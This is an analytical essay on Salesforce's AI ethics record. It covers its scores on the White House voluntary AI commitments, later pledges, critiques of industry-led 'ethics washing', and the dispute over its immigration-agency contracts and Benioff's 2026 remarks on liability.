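Salesforce received these points for each promise:

- Red teaming: 0 of 3
- Information sharing: 2 of 4
- Model weights: 0 of 3
- Outside reports: 0 of 2
- Labelling: 4 of 4
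- Public reporting: 4 of 7
- Research on risks: 3 of 4
- Social problems: 2 of 3

Salesforce scored zero for red teaming despite its 21 exercises. Wang and colleagues knew about the exercises, but they required evidence that the internal ones covered misuse, risks to society and national security, and they found none. They also could not tell whether the two external exercises belonged to an organised programme. They noted that Salesforce had not specified whether its bug bounty scheme covered AI systems. The company could probably have gained some of these points by publishing a page or two more detail about work it had already done.

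Salesforce's full marks for labelling are just as odd. Its main models make no audio or images, so the researchers awarded all four points by default. Without those four questions, the company scores 11 out of 26, or 42 per cent.

Salesforce could also have scored higher by default. The researchers gave Palantir all three points for protecting model weights because they did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Their paper contains two averages for that commitment, 17 and 22.9 per cent, and Palantir's three points account for the difference. If they had treated Salesforce the same way, it would have scored 60 per cent, though that would have been generous, since Salesforce trains models and has weights to protect. Small differences between companies mean little when one judgement about what kind of company is being scored can change the result by ten percentage points.

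The bigger limitation is that the researchers could score only what companies disclosed. A zero means they found too little public evidence, so the company may still have done the work. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish much, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Salesforce sells tools for detecting insider threats, so it may well use them on its own models.

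A point, though, does not show that the pledge changed anything. Salesforce earned one for protecting children because of its role in a task force against child sexual abuse material, but the source for that dates from 2019, four years before the company signed. It earned another for sharing information with other companies because it belongs to the AI Alliance, an industry and research group, though the researchers did not identify anything it had shared there.

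The study is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can check than of how safely Salesforce works. The criticism is still serious because the pledge was meant partly to earn the public's trust. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the problem on the pledge itself. They recommended more precise promises, regular public reports and different commitments for companies with different roles in the supply chain. The last recommendation supports Goldman's point that enterprise AI needs its own standards, but Wang and colleagues wanted those standards to come with evidence outsiders could verify.

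### Later pledges and a new president

Salesforce later made other voluntary commitments. In September 2024, two days after its progress report, it was among more than 100 companies that signed the EU's AI Pact, a promise to start preparing for the AI Act before its requirements applied. Signatories agreed to draw up a strategy for governing AI, identify which of their systems were likely to count as high-risk and teach their staff about AI. There is no penalty for breaking the Pact either, although there are penalties for breaking the AI Act.

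In 2025 Salesforce also filed a report under the Hiroshima framework. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the framework to follow up the G7 code that Goldman and Loeb had welcomed. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they find and manage the risks of advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. The answers are self-reported, but the common questions make companies easier to compare than under the White House pledge, which let each signatory choose its own format.

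President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, but according to Wang and colleagues, nobody undid the companies' commitments to the White House. Before the inauguration, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep those commitments (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection and Scale AI said that they would, and Nvidia said that its position had not changed. Salesforce replied that it would "continue to innovate while creating guardrails in collaboration with global stakeholders", but did not say whether it would keep the pledge. By their own terms, the eight promises should still apply, because Congress has passed no law covering the same issues.

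Experts who spoke to FedScoop expected the new administration to put less pressure on companies to be open about their work. One of them, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, doubted that companies would stop investing in many of the areas the pledge covered. Both predictions are plausible. Salesforce has commercial reasons to test its products and guard its models whoever is president, because its customers would leave if either failed badly, but it has much less reason to publish poor test results.

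## Why do critics distrust ethics led by industry, and how does her position answer them?

At Fortune's London conference in April 2024, Tom Whitaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, asked Goldman how to ensure compliance and get people who talk about AI ethics to "walk the walk".

Goldman replied that Salesforce builds ethics into the product. She calls the method "mindful friction", meaning small obstacles that make a user stop and think where a mistake is likely. Her main example was a marketing tool whose AI picks the audience for an email campaign. If the AI proposes a group defined by demographics, those categories start unticked, and the marketer must tick any they want to use. She said demographics are sometimes fine but can introduce bias, and that people who recently bought dresses may be a better audience than women of a certain age. Another product, which customers use to build predictive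 models, shows a warning if they include postcodes, because a postcode can correlate with race.

This is a good answer about design. Busy people tend to leave defaults alone, so an unticked box probably prevents more careless bias than a page of principles would. But Whitaker had asked about the people who talk about AI ethics, and Goldman answered mostly about their customers. She mentioned that compliance has many layers, "starting with regulation", then moved on to the part that excited her most without explaining who checks Salesforce. Her example was also easy, since the dress buyers may well be the more profitable audience. She did not say what happens when the biased audience buys more, or when the customer that worries the ethics office is worth millions.

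### Ethics in place of law

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethics programmes that make a company look responsible or help it ward off binding rules. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that companies and governments often treat ethics as the soft option when they are unable or unwilling to regulate. He worries that a framework meant to go beyond the law can become an excuse for ignoring it. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved. She took no responsibility for a scandal in which the company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blamed the British government.

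Industry-led ethics can delay regulation without anyone lying. A scandal creates pressure for a law, companies publish principles and hire ethicists, and legislators decide that the problem is being handled. Some people in the industry intend this. Metcalf, Moss and boyd wrote in *Owning Ethics* (2019) that speakers at Silicon Valley ethics events routinely present ethics as self-regulation that will stave off government rules. Parviainen adds in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics* that universities have joined in, with their ethics labs as suppliers and the big companies as buyers in a "virtue economy".

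In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) agrees that ethics washing is growing but warns against the opposite mistake of treating all ethics as a cover for bad behaviour. She defends moral philosophy as a way to question any practice, including self-regulation. Her argument is a reason to look at what a particular corporate ethics office does before dismissing it, though it doesn't defend such offices.

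These critics were writing about the industry as a whole, and their charges may not fit every company. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed activists, scholars and people in industry, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics. Critics of Salesforce itself have mostly focused on its government contracts and its chief executive. The columnist Beth Kowitt (2025), in *Marc Benioff Has Torched His Do-Good CEO Image*, is one example. No prominent critic appears to have singled out Goldman.

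### Ethics staff inside a business

Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people at large technology companies with offices in California. Most were "ethics owners", people in jobs like Goldman's, responsible for ethics across a company. The interviewees worked among colleagues who believed that talented insiders can judge ethical problems for themselves, that technology can solve social problems and that the market rewards the best solutions. Ethics owners were supposed to bring in outside criticism of those beliefs but needed the cooperation of people who held them.

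Market pressure limited companies' ethics work the most. One research leader explained that colleagues would ignore an ethics process that seemed to add no value, "because they don't have to". An executive complained that following rules that don't yet exist puts a company at a disadvantage. Another interviewee said that ethics never makes you money but can save you a lot of it. Metcalf and colleagues warn that under this pressure, ethics can shrink to checklists that give an "illusion of completion". They did not question their interviewees' motives, and their objection would hold even if every ethics officer acted in good faith.

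Goldman works in much the way the critics describe. On Werbach's podcast, she talked about tying risk assessments to business goals to bring colleagues on board. *The next AI winter could be caused by users' trust issues* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that she told the London audience that distrust could bring on the next "AI winter", a period when interest and investment in the technology fall. Her approach is sensible, because an ethics officer who can't persuade product managers will achieve very little. But it works only as long as good conduct is profitable, at least eventually. Salesforce's dealings with the US border and immigration agencies are a harder test of it.

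### The immigration contracts

In March 2018 Salesforce (2018) announced that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) would use its software to recruit agents and manage border activities. By June the government's separation of migrant children from their parents had become a national scandal, and more than 650 employees signed a letter asking Benioff to reconsider the contract. Fortune (2018) reported that he called the separations immoral but refused to cancel the contract. Salesforce then offered $250,000 to RAICES, a group that gives migrants legal help. Its director, Jonathan Ryan, turned the money down because Salesforce would not drop CBP. Fortune (2018) reported that he called the offer an "effort to buy your way out of ethical responsibility".

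Goldman's office grew out of that protest. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a case study that relied on Salesforce's cooperation, describes the letter as the catalyst. Benioff did not want to play "ethics whack-a-mole" with each new controversy, so he set up a central office to spot problems early. The protesters had also asked for policies on ethical use and changes to product design, and the company began work on both. They did not get the contract cancelled, but that decision was Benioff's, and Goldman did not start her job until the following January.

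Salesforce continued to do business with the government. AFSC, a Quaker organisation that campaigns against such contracts, counts $100.7 million of CBP spending on Salesforce products, excluding one large data project. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Salesforce had pitched its AI to another agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), to help it hire 10,000 officers and agents quickly. The newspaper cited screenshots of conversations with federal officials, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE*. It is unclear whether ICE bought anything as a result.

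The dispute resumed in February 2026, when Benioff joked about ICE at a company event in Las Vegas. More than 1,400 employees backed a letter asking him to cancel all potential business with the agency, as Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) reported. The employees objected to the hiring pitch and to a proposal that AI vet reports from ICE's tip line, according to B2B News' *Salesforce staff urge end to ICE deals* (2026). In September about 100 people protested outside the company's annual conference. Gazetteer SF's *Dreamforce protestors demand Marc Benioff 'support democracy'* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Salesforce had dropped its potential business with ICE.

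The February letter raised the concern that ICE's use of Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, could violate the company's own ethics policies, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*. One of the company's principles is that it works to ensure "the direct use of our technologies" upholds equal protections for everyone. The word "direct" matters because, if ICE uses the software for recruitment, any harm to migrants comes later, from what the recruits do. If ICE uses it to vet tips, the link to harm is much more direct, because a wrong judgement could send armed officers to a family's door. That use also seems to count as high-risk under the company's 2023 definition.

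A reasonable counterargument is that voters choose the government that sets immigration policy, and it is not obvious that a software supplier should overrule them. If Salesforce accepts this argument, it should say plainly that its human rights principle does not limit lawful government work.

Neither Goldman nor her office appears to have commented publicly on the ICE dispute, although it falls within their responsibilities. In her early interview with Salesforce, she described a team that examines how customers use the products, and said the company asks its advisory board which areas to "go into (or not)". Her office may have opposed the pitch and lost, approved it, attached conditions or never seen it. Few executives criticise their employer in public, so her silence is weak evidence about her views.

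The evidence about her power is better. Her office makes recommendations, and the chief executive decides. The office has some influence over customers through the company's acceptable use policy. But a rule in that policy spreads its cost over thousands of customers, whereas turning away one large agency means giving up a visible sale. On this point, Metcalf and colleagues' objection looks right.

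### Promises that nobody can enforce

The dispute also shows that outsiders cannot enforce a company's ethical principles. Employees can cite the human rights principle to Benioff, but a migrant cannot sue Salesforce merely for breaking it, and the company decides what it means. Wagner made a similar complaint about the European Commission's 2018 plan for AI ethics guidelines, arguing that turning rights into ethical commitments leaves people with no legal recourse when someone violates them. The White House pledge also gave people no legal recourse, and Wang and colleagues struggled to establish whether companies had kept it.

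Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for a serious ethics programme:

- It involves outsiders early and regularly.
- It has a mechanism for independent external oversight.
- It makes clear how and why it reached its decisions.
- It has a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them.
- It does not use ethics as a substitute for human rights.
- It explains what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

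Salesforce does reasonably well on outside involvement and on standards. According to the World Economic Forum, a small group drew up possible principles from international human rights agreements, and the company then asked all 30,000 employees to rank them. The top five were human rights, privacy, safety, honesty and inclusion. Salesforce does badly on independent oversight, since nobody outside the company can overrule its decisions. It also doesn't appear to publish the reasons for its decisions about particular customers, so outsiders can only guess what happened over ICE.

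### How far her replies go

Goldman's best reply to the charge that companies use ethics to delay regulation is that she asks for binding rules and has signed a text calling for them. But she and Loeb proposed no regulator or penalties, and Salesforce has since lobbied in Brussels for lighter obligations. Her statements are therefore strong evidence that she doesn't want to prevent regulation, but weaker evidence that Salesforce doesn't.

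Binding rules would help more with the commercial limits. The executive who complained about following rules that don't exist would surely agree with Goldman that shared guardrails make it easier to act responsibly. A law would also let an ethics officer say "we aren't allowed to sell this" instead of "we shouldn't". It would supply the missing enforcement too, but only once a legislature passes it, and only if it covers the right conduct. None of the rules Goldman has asked for would clearly stop Salesforce from selling recruitment software to ICE.

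Another reply is that voluntary practices can start before the law and give lawmakers something concrete to build on. Companies were already red-teaming their models when Biden ordered NIST to set standards for it. In Europe, the Commission followed the ethics guidelines that worried Wagner by proposing the AI Act, which has penalties. So voluntary rules do not always prevent binding ones, although the guidelines may still have delayed the law. This reply does not address commercial limits and could make them worse, because companies develop the practices they can afford, and a legislature that copies those practices may copy their limits too.

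The third reply is the advisory board, now called the Ethical Use Advisory Council. Goldman was a member before she took the job. Its outside members have included human rights advocates, AI ethics researchers and academics, who sit alongside executives and front-line employees. The World Economic Forum reported in 2022 that the full council met every quarter and smaller groups met more often. Salesforce paid the outside members and the more junior employees, and had made clear that the payment should not stop them from holding the company to account. It is fair to pay members for their time, but those the company pays are not a fully independent check on it.

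The council helps with one problem that Metcalf and colleagues identified, the belief that insiders can judge everything themselves. A human rights advocate may ask about the family at the other end of the tip line when the engineers have not thought of them. But the council only advises. In 2022 its advice shaped recommendations, and the company's two chief executives had the final say on them. Salesforce could improve on this with little effort by publishing the council's advice on contested sales along with its own response. The council still couldn't stop a sale, but outsiders would know when the company had ignored its advice.

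Salesforce also lists ISO 42001 among the standards it builds into its work. Outside auditors can certify companies against that standard, so it is more than a promise. But it concerns how a company manages AI, and a company that manages AI well can still make a sale that its own principles forbid.

### What Benioff meant in September 2026

Fortune ran an interview with Benioff from 15 September 2026 under the headline "Regulate yourselves or get sued", which was blunter than his own remarks. Herrera reports that he said responsibility lies largely with the companies that make AI, which should prevent harm instead of offering excuses afterwards. He wanted firms to rank their values so that they know which comes first in a conflict, and suggested a public list ranking companies by their ethical standards. He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies, but said product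 liability law could hold them to account, as it does a carmaker whose vehicle malfunctions.

So Benioff was asking the public to rely on more than good intentions. A court can award damages, which an advisory council can't. But lawsuits usually come after an injury, and Benioff also said that companies must be held responsible "before people are hurt". The threat of a suit deters a company only if it expects its victims to discover what happened and win. Product liability also deals mainly with physical injury and damaged property, so the woman refused a loan in the earlier example would find it hard to use, as would a migrant wrongly flagged by tip-line software.

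In January Benioff had been more willing to call for regulation. He told CNBC that "there has to be some regulation" of AI (Cawley, 2026, *Salesforce CEO*). That month Fortune (2026) also covered his campaign against Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. These remarks share a concern with liability, while Goldman puts more weight on rules that everyone knows beforehand. The two positions are compatible, and many industries have both safety rules and lawsuits, but in September Benioff would not endorse the rules that Goldman had asked for in 2023.

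He also told Herrera that technology companies must hold themselves responsible for safety because only they know what is going on in their labs, but outsiders' lack of knowledge is at least as good a reason to send in inspectors.
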